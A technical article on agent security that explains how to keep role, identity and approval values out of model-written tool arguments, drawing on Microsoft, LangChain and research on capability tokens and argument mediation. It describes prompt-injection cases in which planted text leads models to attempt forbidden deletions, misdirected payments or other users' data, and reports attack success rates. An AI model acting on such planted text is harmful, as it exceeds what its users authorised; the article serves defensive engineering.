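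OPA has no fixed format for `input`, so the caller chooses its structure. Microsoft notes that general-purpose engines such as OPA and Cedar do not define when an agent should consult them or what state to collect. Whether an OPA rule is protected from name collisions therefore depends on how the application builds the `input` document.

### Microsoft's draft of May 2026

Microsoft's *Agent OS Policy Engine* (2026), a draft specification dated May 16, covers these questions in unusual detail. It defines the policy engine of the Agent Governance Toolkit, Microsoft's open-source software for controlling agents. Implementations in five programming languages must follow it.

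A tool call reaches the engine as a request with the tool's name in `tool_name` and its arguments in a separate `arguments` dictionary. The request may also contain a call ID, an agent ID and metadata. The engine's default check denies the call in any of these cases, which it tests in order:

1. The policy requires human approval.
2. The policy has a list of allowed tools and this tool isn't on it.
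3. The text of the arguments matches a blocked pattern.
4. The agent has reached its limit of tool calls.

The settings for these tests come from a policy object, not from the request, so an argument named `require_human_approval` would not affect the approval setting.

Each rule in a policy file has one condition, made up of a field, an operator and a value, as in `token_count gt 4096`. The field is a dot path into a dictionary called the execution context. The adapter, which connects the engine to an agent framework, supplies this dictionary. One example in Microsoft's *Tutorial 01 — Policy Engine* passes a flat context containing `tool_name` and `token_count`. In another, the adapter builds the context from an incoming message, with keys such as `agent`, `message` and `timestamp`.

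Dot paths also work with nested dictionaries. An adapter for the shop could put the arguments under `arguments` and the user's details under `user`, and the rules could then use `arguments.amount` and `user.role`. A condition compares a field with a fixed value, so it can't test whether an order's tenant equals the user's. The adapter could make that comparison and store the result as a trusted field. The shop could instead write the rule for OPA or Cedar, which the engine can query if none of its own rules match.

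The draft requires any condition on a missing field to be false, whichever operator it uses, and a missing field must not cause an error. For example, a rule might deny a refund if `approval.status` is not equal to "approved". If the adapter hasn't set that field, the condition is false and the rule doesn't apply. The engine then tries its remaining rules, then any outside engine, and finally takes the default action.

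That default action is "allow" if the policy file doesn't specify one or if the engine has no policy file. For refunds, the shop would want to set it to "deny", as the tutorial's example for production systems does, and write rules for when to allow a call.

Separately, the engine must deny an action if an unexpected exception occurs while it loads a policy or matches a condition. This requirement doesn't cover missing fields, because the draft doesn't treat them as exceptions. An adapter can handle them by checking that required trusted values are present before it calls the engine.

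When the engine loads a saved policy, it must silently ignore fields it doesn't recognise, so that older software can read newer policies. A team that wants misspelled settings to cause an error would need its own test for them.

The draft also warns about adapters that share a process with the agent, because an attacker who took over the agent could alter the context. No arrangement of names would prevent this attack. For high-security deployments, the draft recommends evaluating policies in a separate process or signing the context's fields. The engine must also record the context with every decision, so that a reviewer can see which value a rule read.

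### The Agent Control Specification

Version 5.0 of the toolkit adopts a newer policy layer, the Agent Control Specification (ACS). Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification* describes ACS as a public preview whose details may change, and Agent Governance Toolkit's *Agent Control Specification (ACS)* lists the version as 0.3.1-beta.

ACS fixes the top level of the policy input. The application sends a complete snapshot of the current state, and ACS turns it into an input that Microsoft divides into five parts:

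| Field | Contents for a tool call |
|---|---|
| `intervention_point` | The stage of the agent's work, here just before a tool runs |
| `policy_target` | The arguments |
| `snapshot` | Everything the application sent, such as roles and approval status |
| `annotations` | Results from classifiers or from models that judge the call |
| `tool` | The tool's name and security labels |

A refund rule would read the amount at `policy_target.value.amount` and the role at a path such as `snapshot.user.role`. The snapshot also contains the tool call, because ACS finds the arguments there. Rule writers therefore can't trust everything in the snapshot, and the team's list of names needs a separate entry for each path under `snapshot`.

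ACS writes each classifier's result only under that classifier's name in `annotations`, so the result can't replace a role. The result's content still depends on the text the classifier examined, which may come from an attacker. ACS also reserves the prefix `runtime_error:` for reasons that the engine itself gives for a decision, so a policy rule can't make its own denial look like an engine failure.

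Microsoft's *Tutorial 55* shows that ACS denies a call if there is no value at the configured path to the tool's name. A rule's author must still handle missing values that only the rule reads. The tutorial's sample policy allows an email unless one of its rules applies. That default suits a lesson about blocking one outside domain, but a refund policy should deny refunds unless a rule allows them.

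A rule can also change the arguments, for example by removing a tracking code from an email, and the application must then run the tool with the changed arguments. An early release of *agt-policies*, the Python package that connects ACS to Agent Governance Toolkit, returns audit fields named `input_identity` and `enforced_identity`. Their names suggest that a reviewer can use them to distinguish the call that was checked from the call that the application was allowed to run.

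When the package converts rules from the older format, it rejects any configuration in which no stage of the agent's work uses them, since they would never run. It also stores the prepared rules outside the agent's working folder so that nothing with access to that folder can overwrite them before the check.

ACS keeps no state between calls, so the application must supply every fact about the user each time. If the application copies a role from the tool call into `snapshot.user.role`, the rule will read the correct path and still get a value that the model wrote.

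## Where role, identity and approval values should come from

Nested layouts and closed schemas keep a model's argument out of `user.role`, but they don't determine what the application puts there.

Applications get roles, identities and approvals from four kinds of source. The table runs from weakest to strongest:

| Source | Example in the shop | What must go wrong for a false role to reach the check |
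|---|---|---|
| The model's output | The model copies the role from its prompt into the tool call | The model makes a mistake or follows planted text |
| The application, in the agent's own process | Code reads the role from the login session and passes it beside the arguments | That code has a bug, or an attacker runs code in the process |
| A separate proxy or gateway | A gateway reads the role from a login token before it forwards the call | The gateway has a fault, or a call goes around it |
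| A signed value, verified at execution | The refund service verifies a signed permission that expires | Someone steals the signing key, or the issuer signs the wrong thing |

Moving from the first row to the second brings the biggest improvement and often takes only a few lines of code. The methods in the last two rows protect against attackers with more access, but they take more work to build and run.

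The ranking only covers how a value gets from its origin to the check. If the issuer of a signed permission took the role from the model, the signature protects that role even if it is false. A trusted source can also be out of date or wrong, and a stronger link to it doesn't correct the error.

### A user ID that passes through the model

Microsoft's *LLM Prompt Injection Considerations With Tool Use* (2024) describes a pattern from a customer project. A team adds an assistant to an existing web application so that logged-in users can ask it to search their transactions. In the first version, the model fills in an object with four fields: `user_id`, `period_from`, `period_to` and `search_string`.

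The application already knows the user's ID, but it puts the ID in the prompt next to the user's question and relies on the model to copy it into `user_id`. The search function then builds the backend URL from the value the model wrote. If the question mentions a different ID, the model may copy that one instead, and the function will search another user's transactions.

The mistake in this code is to send a known user ID through the model and read it back. The ID is trusted when it enters the prompt, but it comes back as a model-supplied argument, even if the model copied it correctly. The code doesn't merge anything, and a closed schema would accept the call because `user_id` is a declared field.

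Microsoft's repair takes `user_id` out of the object that the model fills in and passes the user's details to the function separately. In outline:

```python
class TransactionSearch(BaseModel):   # the model fills this in
    period_from: str
    period_to: str
    search_string: str

def search_transactions(search, user_info):   # the application supplies user_info
    user_id = user_info["user_id"]
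    ...
```

The function's signature now shows which values come from the model. Microsoft's repaired prompt still contains the user's details, but that doesn't affect access because no code reads the ID from the model's output.

The published example reads the ID with Python's `get` method, which returns `None` if the ID is missing, so a failed lookup leads to a search for a user called "None". Anyone copying the example would be safer using square brackets, as in the outline above, because they raise an error instead.

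A comment in the example gives two possible sources for the user's details: the request from the browser, or an identity token combined with a database lookup. The second is safer because users control what their browsers send. If a server accepts a user ID from the body of a request, the user can choose the ID instead of the model.

How much damage the first version can do depends on how the application logs in to the backend. If it uses a credential tied to the current user, the backend can refuse requests for other people's data. If it uses one service credential for everyone, the backend has no basis for refusing them, and an attacker could go through all users' records. Microsoft tells teams that use a shared credential to act immediately and recommends OAuth's on-behalf-of flow, which sends the user's identity with each call to the backend. The shop's refund service could then compare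 the order's tenant with the user's tenant itself, so a mistake in the agent's policy check alone would not release the money.

### How LangChain injects values

LangChain, a popular framework for building agents, automates much of this separation. An older guide, LangChain's *How to pass run time values to tools*, uses a tool that saves a user's favourite pets. The model should supply the pets, and the application should supply the user's ID. This takes five steps:

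1. The developer marks the `user_id` parameter with `InjectedToolArg`.
2. LangChain produces two schemas. The full one requires `pets` and `user_id`, but the one it sends to the model contains only `pets`.
3. The model writes a tool call with `pets` as its only argument.
4. The application copies the call and sets `user_id` in the copy's arguments.
5. LangChain validates the combined arguments and runs the tool.

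In the fourth step, the code assigns `user_id` on every call, so the model can't override the trusted value or fill in a missing one. The code works on a copy of the arguments, so the record of what the model wrote stays intact.

After the fourth step, however, `pets` and `user_id` are in the same flat object. The fifth step can confirm that `user_id` is text, but not who wrote it. A policy check should therefore read each value from its own source, not from the combined object.

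LangChain's current reference pages describe the same basic order. According to *InjectedToolArg*, the framework leaves marked arguments out of the schema for the model and injects them during execution. *InjectedState* describes injecting values from the agent's working state after the model writes the call and before the tool runs.

For new code, LangChain recommends replacing `InjectedState` and several similar features with a single parameter named `runtime`. A component called `ToolNode` fills it in, and the schema sent to the model omits it. LangChain reserves the names `runtime` and `config`, so a tool that uses either for an ordinary argument causes an error. One reserved name can cover many trusted values because the `runtime` object contains them all.

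Not everything in that object is equally trustworthy. LangChain's *ToolRuntime* lists its contents, which include these:

| Part of `runtime` | What it holds | What can change it during a run |
|---|---|---|
| `context` | Data that the application passes in when it starts the run | Nothing, since LangChain describes it as immutable |
| `state` | The conversation and any custom fields | Tools |
| `store` | Memory that lasts across conversations | Tools |
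| `server_info` | The authenticated user and other details from LangChain's Agent Server | The server provides it |

LangChain suggests `context` for user IDs, and a role belongs there too. A role in `state` or `store` is riskier because tools can write to both, and the value a tool writes may come from an argument the model supplied. `server_info` is a good source on Agent Server but is empty elsewhere, including in local tests, so code that relies on it must deny the call when it is missing.

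### Validate the arguments, then add trusted values

Injected values can cause validation to fail when a tool's schema forbids extra fields. LangChain had this problem, according to *fix(core): strip injected args before validation for strict schemas*, a page on CodSpeed, a service that measures the performance of code changes. LangChain passed the application's injected arguments to the validator along with the model's arguments, and the validator rejected the call because the schema didn't declare the injected ones. In December 2025, a developer proposed a change that sets the injected arguments aside, validates the rest, and then adds the injected ones back.

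A developer who runs into this error might open the schema or declare the injected field in it. Both make the error go away, but they also stop the schema from catching a model-supplied value. Suppose the shop injects `tenant` into the refund tool's arguments:

| Order of steps | Schema | Ordinary call | Call in which the model wrote `tenant` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add `tenant`, then validate | Closed, without `tenant` | Refused | Refused |
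| Add `tenant`, then validate | Open | Accepted | Accepted |
| Add `tenant`, then validate | Closed, with `tenant` | Accepted | Accepted |
| Validate, then add `tenant` | Closed, without `tenant` | Accepted | Refused |

Only the last row gives the right answer for both calls. In the middle two rows, safety depends entirely on whether the injection code always overwrites `tenant`.

A similar problem appears in the LangChain forum thread *@tool `args_schema` conflicts with `runtime`*, where a user reported that LangChain didn't inject `runtime` unless the custom schema included it. A later reply said that the latest packages should fix this. Both problems seem to come from using one schema to describe both what the model may write and everything the function receives. In new code, it is simpler to give the closed schema only the model's arguments and add the trusted values after those arguments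 pass validation.

Error messages shown to the model should also leave out injected arguments. If the application forgets to inject `user_id` and the model is told that it's missing, the model may well try to supply one. LangChain's `ToolInvocationError`, which `ToolNode` raises for invalid arguments, can carry a filtered list of problems that omits injected arguments. Developers still need the full list, because a missing injected value is a fault in the application.

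### Identity passed when the agent starts

LangChain's `context` is one way to supply an identity at the start of a run. The Strands Agents toolkit has another, in a package that connects it to Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit. According to the Strands Agents documentation, the application passes the user's role and ID in an `invocation_state` object when it calls the agent. A developer-supplied function, `principal_resolver`, turns these into a principal such as an `Admin` with the ID `alice`. Policies then match tool calls against patterns such as `User::*`, which means any principal of type `User`.

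A second function can add other facts, such as the tenant or the deployment environment, which rules read under the prefix `session.`. The package also counts calls to each tool, so a rule that allows fewer than five emails relies on the application's count, not on the model's account of what it has done.

The model doesn't write `invocation_state`, but the developer has to fill it from the login session and decide what happens when a value is missing. In the documentation's example, a missing role becomes `User` and a missing ID becomes `anonymous`. A sample policy lets every `User` search and read files. That may be fine for a public help page, but a failed session lookup would look the same as a guest visit.

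The sample function for extra facts sets the environment to "development" if a server variable is missing. A rule that forbids deletions only in production would not apply on a production server without that variable. "Production" would be a safer fallback.

The package denies any call that no policy matches. If an error occurs during the check, the package raises the error by default, but a developer can configure it to deny the call or let it proceed. Letting a refund call proceed after such an error would be a mistake.

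### Identity attached outside the agent's process

Microsoft's draft of May 2026 warns that an attacker who takes over the agent could alter trusted values held in the same process. This is unlikely for a shop assistant with three fixed tools. The risk is greater for a coding agent or an application that loads tools written by strangers, because both may run untrusted code in that process. A separate proxy or gateway keeps trusted values out of that code's reach. AWS's gateway and Teleport's program both work this way, taking the user's identity from a login token rather than from the agent.

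The design by Millstone and colleagues shows why the agent's own identity matters as much as the user's. Their proxy applies two policies to each call. The data owner's policy sets the maximum any agent may do, and a second policy, which the proxy finds using the agent's identity, narrows this for a particular agent. If an agent could supply its own identity, it could pose as one with no second policy and get everything the owner allows. The platform therefore attaches the identity to each call outside the arguments, and the proxy refuses the call if it can't establish who is calling.

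This protection depends on every call going through the proxy. Leaving a tool off the agent's list isn't enough if the agent can still call it. The proxy also holds the backend credential, so the agent can't use it to contact the backend directly. When several agents work together, the platform has to attach the identity of the agent making each call, not just that of the agent that started the task.

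With the boundary in place, completed tasks fell from 79.1% to 60.9%, but this loss is hard to separate from the benefit because the test set was built around cases where the policy should intervene. Agents with the boundary completed 90.0% of runs on the five tasks that the policy left unchanged, 71.7% on the 54 where it narrowed the request or the response, and none on the 12 that it denied or held. The share of runs that were both useful and safe rose from 22.0% to 58.9%.

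The proxy makes no extra model calls, but the researchers didn't measure how much delay it adds. They also tested the boundary as a whole, so the results don't show how much of the improvement came from attaching identity this way.

### Tokens that the runtime issues and checks

A capability token is a signed permission for a particular action. The program that carries out the action can verify this permission itself instead of relying on whatever the previous program sent.

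A token in the model's prompt doesn't enforce anything by itself. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (Leong, 2026) treats such a token as advice that the model may ignore. In one test with a forged instruction in the context, three of four models attempted a forbidden deletion at least 99.4% of the time, and the runtime's check blocked those attempts.

In Leong's main design, the runtime issues the token before calling the model and never shows the model the token. Each token expires and permits one kind of action within a fixed scope, such as deleting files in one folder. When the model writes a tool call, the runtime takes the file path from the parsed arguments and compares it with the token's scope. The model can propose any path, but it can't change which paths the token covers.

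Leong tested this in a sandbox with three models. In trials without a token, all 127 of the models' attempts at a privileged action failed. In trials with a token, all 83 attempts outside its scope failed. In 34 of those, the path appeared to be inside the permitted folder but led elsewhere through a link. A check that only compared the text of the paths would have allowed all 34, so the runtime has to work out where a path leads before comparing it.

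These results show that the checks worked as written. As Leong notes, they don't measure resistance to a determined attacker. The test also left out stolen keys, simultaneous requests and the delay the checks add. Legitimate deletions succeeded in 120 of 150 trials, mostly because the test cut off long model outputs. With a higher output limit, 144 of 150 succeeded.

In the most important result, planted text asked for a deletion within the token's scope, and the deletion went through in 31 of 42 trials. The design permits this failure because the token correctly showed that the runtime allowed deletions in that folder, but couldn't show that anyone wanted this one. A token for "refunds under $500 today" would have the same weakness, so a token's scope should be as narrow as the work allows.

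### The conditions for an AgentCap token

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AGENTCAP*, describe a system that issues a new token for each proposed tool call. A policy engine outside the model first tests seven conditions and refuses the token if any of them fails:

| Condition | Where the value comes from |
|---|---|
| The agent isn't locked down after earlier trouble | AgentCap's own record |
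| The tool is in the catalogue | The model names it, and the policy lists the valid tools |
| Protected arguments have support from a trusted source | AgentCap's record of where each value appeared |
| The stated purpose is one that the policy permits for this tool | The model |
| The agent's trust score is high enough | AgentCap, from earlier outcomes |
| The session holds tokens for any required earlier steps | AgentCap's own record |
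| The new token wouldn't complete a forbidden combination | AgentCap's own record |

The stated purpose is the weakest of these, and the researchers don't treat it as evidence that the agent means well. A misled agent can give a permitted purpose. The purpose condition still stops an agent from using a token issued for one purpose under another.

The third condition addresses harmful values in arguments the model is supposed to supply, a problem that separate namespaces can't solve. In a sample policy for payments, the recipient is a protected argument. AgentCap refuses the payment if the recipient's name appears only in a document the agent read, but accepts it if the user also named the recipient. Whoever writes the policy has to mark which arguments need this protection and which sources count as trusted.

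A gateway verifies the token just before the tool runs. It checks the token's signature, expiry time and remaining uses, the identity of the agent presenting it, and whether it matches the requested action and resource. In the sample policy, a payment token lasts 30 seconds and works once. The guarantees assume that the policy is correct, that nobody has stolen the keys, and that agents can't reach the tools by another route.

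One agent can pass part of its authority to another, but only within the same session. If *a*, *r*, *b*, *e* and *d* are the action, resource, number of uses, expiry time and remaining number of handovers in the first agent's token, the second agent's token must satisfy:

- *a*′ = *a* and *r*′ = *r*
- *b*′ ≤ *b* and *e*′ ≤ *e*
- *d*′ < *d*

The second agent therefore never gets a different or larger permission, and the chain has to end because *d* falls at every step.

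The researchers tested AgentCap on two sets of simulated tasks, AgentDojo and InjecAgent, in which planted text tries to make the agent do something harmful:

| Test and model | Attacks that succeeded, without and with AgentCap | Fall in ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.63% → 5.09% | 3.1 points |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.23% → 0.00% | 7.2 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.24% → 8.63% | 3.9 points |
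| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 11.95% → 0.00% | 2.0 points |

Each result comes from a single run, and the researchers didn't adapt the attacks to AgentCap. They wrote the policies from the task descriptions before running the tests. Real users ask for things that nobody described in advance, so AgentCap could refuse more legitimate work outside the tests. Some of the remaining attacks got through because the policy left an argument unprotected or a source unlabelled.

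Issuing a token took a median of 66.9 microseconds and verifying it took 79.9. Both are far less than a model takes to write the call, so delay is not a serious objection.

The trust score may be a bigger practical problem. By default, an agent starts at 0.8, and each refusal multiplies its score by 0.7. The sample payment rule requires at least 0.8, so one refusal lowers the score to 0.56 and blocks the agent's payments. Each normal outcome then closes 1% of the gap between the score and 1, so the agent needs 79 normal outcomes to get back to 0.8. Models make ordinary mistakes, so a shop using this rule would probably want a lower threshold or a faster recovery.

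If the shop's agent has a few fixed tools in one application, a role injected from the login session is enough. A gateway makes sense if the agent can run code or if several teams connect agents to the same backend. Signed tokens are most useful when a permission has to pass through programs that the final service doesn't trust.

### Approval as a record of one decision

An approval needs more care than a role because it applies to one action at one time. Suppose the application sets a trusted field, `approved`, to true after a manager agrees to the $180 refund on order 4471. The model can't write to that field, so there is no collision. But the field doesn't show which refund the manager approved, and if it stays true for the rest of the session, it covers refunds the manager never saw.

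The application should instead keep a record of the decision and tie it to the exact call:

1. When a refund needs approval, the application stores the complete call and doesn't run it.
2. A manager logs in through a page that the agent can't use, sees the stored call and decides.
3. The application records the decision, who made it and when it expires.
4. Before the refund runs, the application finds the record, confirms that it matches the call, and marks it as used.
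5. The application sets `approval.status` to "approved" for this call only, and the policy check runs again with the current role and tenant.

To compare calls, the application can store a digest, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the call changes:

```python
def call_digest(tool, arguments, user):
    call = {
        "tool": tool,
        "arguments": arguments,
        "user": user["id"],
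        "tenant": user["tenant"],
    }
    text = json.dumps(call, sort_keys=True)
    return hashlib.sha256(text.encode()).hexdigest()
```

Sorting the keys keeps the order of the model's arguments from affecting the digest. If two equivalent calls still produce different digests, perhaps because one has 180 and the other 180.0, the application asks for approval again, which is annoying but safe.

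After the manager approves the $180 refund, the two designs treat later calls very differently:

| What happens next | `approved` stays true for the session | Record tied to the call |
|---|---|---|
| The model tries again with $500 | Allow | Deny, because the digest differs |
| The model repeats the $180 refund | Allow a second payment | Deny, because the record is used |
| The model refunds a different order | Allow | Deny, because the digest differs |
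| The refund arrives a month later, in a session that is still open | Allow | Deny, because the record has expired |

Millstone and colleagues describe a production system with a similar design. It ties each decision to a digest of the request, the person who decided and the policy version, and then runs only the call it held. A decision that arrives after the deadline has no effect. Their experiments don't test this part, because the prototype they released can hold a call but never resumes it. The reasoning behind the design is still sound, and the shop could build a simple version with one database table.

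The application must check the record and mark it as used in the same database operation. Otherwise, two copies of the call that arrive together could both find an unused record. The application may also crash after it sends the refund but before it receives the result. The researchers recommend handling this with an idempotency key, a unique reference that lets the refund service recognise a repeated request and pay only once.

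Sometimes one program has to send an approval to another. In OpenClaw's CVE-2026-28466, the receiving program trusted an approval field that a client could write. The shop can instead send the record's ID to the refund service, which looks up the record and computes the digest of the call it is about to run. If the service can't reach the database, the shop can send a signed copy of the record, but the service must then keep its own list of the records it has used. The ID doesn't have to be secret and can pass through the model, because it permits nothing without a matching, unused record.

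## Testing the check and knowing what a pass leaves out

A policy input with no collisions today can gain one when somebody adds a tool, changes a rule or installs a library that merges objects. Ordinary tool calls probably won't reveal the collision, so the tests have to put trusted names in the arguments and confirm that the trusted values don't change.

### The property to test

Let *s* be the login session together with the application's own records, *n* the tool name and *a* the model's arguments. The application turns these into a policy input, build(*s*, *n*, *a*). Let trusted(*p*) be the part of a policy input *p* outside `arguments`. The property is:

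trusted(build(*s*, *n*, *a*)) = trusted(build(*s*, *n*, *a*′)) for all arguments *a* and *a*′

For a fixed session and tool, changing the model's arguments must never change a trusted value, though it may still change the decision. For example, a refund amount is an argument, and a support worker can refund $80 without approval but not $180.

The equation is a simple case of non-interference, an idea from *Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982). One group of users doesn't interfere with another if deleting all the first group's commands from any history leaves the other group's output unchanged. In the shop, the model is the first group, and the trusted part of the policy input is the output. Deleting the model's contribution means replacing *a* with an empty set of arguments. If every *a* gives the same trusted values as the empty set, then any two sets of arguments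 give the same trusted values.

According to SRI, the institute where they worked, the theory has been a successful foundation for military systems that separate levels of secrecy. The same mathematics applies to a policy check, although the check has to stop untrusted data from flowing in rather than secrets from flowing out.

Unlike Goguen and Meseguer's definition, which covers whole histories, the equation covers only one call. It can therefore miss the effects of earlier calls, as with prototype pollution. A thorough test makes a call with unusual arguments, builds the input for an ordinary second call, and compares it with the input that a fresh process builds for the same ordinary call.

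The test needs two runs because one run can't show whether the model's arguments influenced a trusted value. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) explains that secure information flow can't be expressed as a property of single runs. For example, you can't tell from a single log entry with the role "manager" whether the arguments affected that role.

Two of the refund tool's trusted values, `order.tenant` and `approval.status`, correctly depend on the arguments, because the application uses the arguments to look them up. For these two values, the test should keep the declared arguments fixed and vary only the other arguments. A separate test should confirm that each value matches the database.

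### Thirty-six cases for the refund tool

Apart from `tool`, the trusted part of the refund's policy input uses six names: `user`, `role`, `tenant`, `order`, `approval` and `status`. Each test case puts one of these names in the arguments. The trusted value is either present or absent, and the argument's value is text, a boolean or an object, which makes 6 × 2 × 3 = 36 cases. With Python's pytest library, they fit in one function:

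```python
NAMES    = ["user", "role", "tenant", "order", "approval", "status"]
VALUES   = ["manager", True, {"role": "manager"}]
ORDINARY = {"order_id": "4471", "amount": 180}

def outcome(session, arguments):
    try:
        return trusted(build(session, "issue_refund", arguments))
    except MissingValue:
        return "refused"

@pytest.mark.parametrize("name", NAMES)
@pytest.mark.parametrize("present", [True, False])
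@pytest.mark.parametrize("value", VALUES)
def test_argument_changes_nothing_trusted(name, present, value):
    session = SAMPLE if present else without(SAMPLE, name)
    ordinary = outcome(session, ORDINARY)
    unusual  = outcome(session, {**ORDINARY, name: value})
    assert unusual == ordinary
```

`SAMPLE` is a test session with its order and approval records, and `without` removes every occurrence of a name from it. The application denies calls with missing trusted values, so if a model-supplied argument fills in for a missing value, an input that would have been refused is accepted.

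Suppose a team ran the same cases on flat policy inputs, with all six names at the top level and no type checks. The failures would be:

| Construction | Trusted value present (18 cases) | Trusted value absent (18 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments merged last | 18 fail | 18 fail |
| Trusted values merged last | None fail | 18 fail |
| Arguments in their own sub-object | None fail | None fail |

A team that tested only with complete sessions would pass the middle row.

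The sample values have to differ from the test values. If the sample user were already a manager, the test would pass even if an argument replaced the role with "manager". The sample refund should also have no approval, because an extra argument changes the call's digest, which would correctly cancel the approval.

The function calls `build` directly, without the schema check that normally comes first. A closed schema refuses all 36 calls, so with the schema in place the test wouldn't check the layout. The team should also send the 36 calls through the complete path and confirm that the refund function never runs. If both sets of tests pass, a later mistake in the schema won't by itself expose a trusted value.

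A Python dictionary can't hold the same key twice, so tests for repeated names have to send JSON text through the real parser. If any component ignores capitalisation, the tests also need spellings such as `Role`. The application refuses calls to unknown tools, so the trusted tool name is always present, and an argument named `tool` doesn't need test cases where the trusted value is missing.

### New tools and the call that runs

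The 36 cases cover one tool. Another test can examine every tool's schema and fail if a tool declares a reserved name:

```python
REVIEWED = {("add_staff", "role")}

def test_reserved_names_in_tools():
    found = {(tool.name, arg)
             for tool in all_tools()
             for arg in argument_names(tool.schema)
             if simplify(arg) in RESERVED}
    assert found <= REVIEWED
```

`simplify` converts names to lowercase and removes dashes and underscores, and `argument_names` includes nested arguments. The `add_staff` tool has a legitimate `role` argument, which someone has reviewed and added to the list of exceptions. When the arguments are in their own sub-object, a new entry isn't a collision, but it's a good reason to look for code that flattens the input. An application that loads tools at run time should repeat the comparison whenever a server's list changes.

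Another test replaces the refund function with one that only records its arguments. The test sends an allowed call through the whole application, including any queue or retry code, and compares the recorded arguments with those in the policy input. For a remote refund service, the recorder should be placed where the service receives the request, so that it would also catch code that forwards the original JSON instead of the checked values.

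The application can make a similar comparison on live calls. *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Ameur, Mendes and Bouzefrane, 2027) describes IntentFlow, a research prototype that computes a digest of the tool name and arguments when it approves a call. It recomputes the digest just before the tool runs and refuses the call if the two differ. A team can test this by having a dummy plugin change the amount between the two digests.

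### Recording where each value came from

An audit log usually records the values that a check read. It's more useful if it also records their sources:

```json
[
  { "path": "user.role",        "value": "support", "source": "login session" },
  { "path": "approval.status",  "value": "none",    "source": "approval records" },
  { "path": "arguments.amount", "value": 180,       "source": "model" }
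]
```

A reviewer can then search for any path outside `arguments` whose source is the model. This could reveal a mistake that the layout can't prevent, such as a programmer copying a role from the tool call into `user.role`.

The code that first reads a value has to label it with its source, and the label has to stay with the value when other code copies it. If the logging code instead works out the source from the path, every `user.role` will appear to come from the login session, including one that came from the model.

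*PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that stores a fixed copy of each agent's tool call before checking it and records an origin for every argument. A value derived from others inherits their origins. The system only adds entries to its record, so somebody can recheck a decision later without running the agent again. For the shop, a plain table of paths, values and sources is probably enough, but it will contain customers' data and needs the same protection as the orders.

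### What review, generated tests and proof establish

Of the three, only code review can find a bad assumption, such as a rule that trusts a field nobody protects. It is less reliable for finding mistakes in details. The best evidence comes from Cedar, AWS's policy language. Its developers wrote a short model of the language in Lean, a programming language for machine-checked proofs, and tested the production code against it. *How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Headley and colleagues, 2024) reports that the proofs uncovered four bugs and generated tests uncovered another 21, and describes such bugs as the kind that evade code review and unit tests.

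Generated tests check a property on many automatically produced inputs. A failure proves that the property is false, but a pass only means that none of those inputs broke it. A generator that picked random four-letter argument names would produce the trusted name `role` about once in 457,000 attempts, so the generator should draw from the list of trusted names instead.

Hriţcu, Lampropoulos and colleagues (2014) measured this effect in *Testing Noninterference, Quickly*. They put known bugs into simple simulated computers that were meant to keep secrets, then ran pairs of programs that differed only in the secret values. Their best methods found more than 45 bugs, and the time needed depended heavily on how they generated the programs and exactly which property they tested. Checking the machine after every step could be much more effective than comparing only the final results.

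Testing the policy input as well as the decision catches collisions that don't change the decision. For example, if an argument replaces the user's role on an $80 refund that the check allows for either role, a test of the decision passes, but a test of the policy input fails because the role is wrong.

Cedar's tests ran for six hours a day on each target and still missed bugs. Disselkoen and colleagues list nine, most of them in code that the tests never called or on inputs that the generators never produced. In one, the code that reads schemas accepted unknown attributes, and the tests missed it because none supplied a malformed schema. A team that relies on closed schemas should therefore test invalid schemas as well as invalid calls.

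A proof covers every input, but only for the code and assumptions it includes. For the shop, much of the proof can come from how the programmer writes `build`:

```python
def build(session, tool, arguments):
    return {
        "tool": tool,
        "user": user_facts(session),
        "order": order_facts(session, arguments["order_id"]),
        "approval": approval_facts(session, tool, arguments),
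        "arguments": arguments,
    }
```

`user_facts` never receives the arguments, so the user's role and tenant can't depend on them unless the function reads something that another part of the program has changed. `order_facts` receives only the order number. `approval_facts` receives everything, so it deserves the closest review. A reviewer can confirm all this by reading five lines, without special software.

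Larger systems need proof tools. *SymCert* (Torlak, 2026) explains that Cedar's developers must prove each new policy analysis correct because testing alone often misses subtle mistakes in how an analysis translates policies into logic. Those proofs cover Cedar and its analyses, but not the customer's code that fills in the request.

Even a perfectly verified policy function can get its trusted values from a model's output, which leaves a large gap in some designs. *VeriGuard* (2025), for example, describes a system that generates policy functions and verifies them before use. In its experiments, a component based on a language model reads data about the agent and fills in the function's arguments.

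A proof and an experiment may also concern different versions of a system. Li and colleagues prove their guarantees for a strict version of PACE, but all their experiments use a looser one, which can restore a call that one of its two checks has blocked. The looser version had the lowest attack success in 62 of 79 comparisons and tied for lowest in 14. These results are good evidence for using the looser version, but they don't test the guarantees proved for the strict one.

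### Wrong values from trusted places

All the tests so far check whether a value came from the right place, but such a value can still be wrong. For example, if a user asks an agent to send a summary to "my manager" and the agent picks the legal team's address from the company directory, the address comes from a trusted source, but the user didn't authorise that recipient.

Ameur and colleagues tested this in a study released in November 2026. They wrote 50 attacks in which the wrong recipient, meeting participant, file path or network endpoint came from trusted internal material, along with 50 benign tasks. They compared several ways of checking the arguments:

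- A provenance-only check accepts any value from a trusted source.
- A verbatim check, modelled on a system named CaMeL, accepts a value only if the user's request contains it word for word.
- A contract-only check compares each value with a list of what the user authorised.
- IntentFlow combines such a list with a provenance check and with directories that translate phrases such as "my manager" into addresses.

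| Check | Attacks that went through, out of 50 | Benign tasks refused, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance only | 50 | 0 |
| Verbatim | 0 | 16 |
| Contract only | 2 | 0 |
| IntentFlow | 0 | 0 |

The provenance-only result follows from the design, because every wrong value came from a source the check accepts. The verbatim check refused 16 benign tasks because the user had referred to a person or an endpoint by another name.

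Two attacks passed the contract-only check because of a labelling error in the benchmark. In both tasks, the list of authorised values wrongly included the attacker's endpoint, so the check allowed the attacks even though it applied the list correctly. IntentFlow blocked both because it also looked up the endpoint named in the request.

IntentFlow's perfect score is weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers supplied the lists of authorised values instead of having a model work them out from each request, and compiled the directories by hand. On a separate set of endpoint tasks, IntentFlow blocked all 30 attacks but also refused 16 of 30 legitimate requests. Asking the user about unclear cases reduced the refusals to two, assuming the user always answered correctly. The other methods in the table are simplified versions written by the researchers, so the study doesn't establish how the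 original systems would rank.

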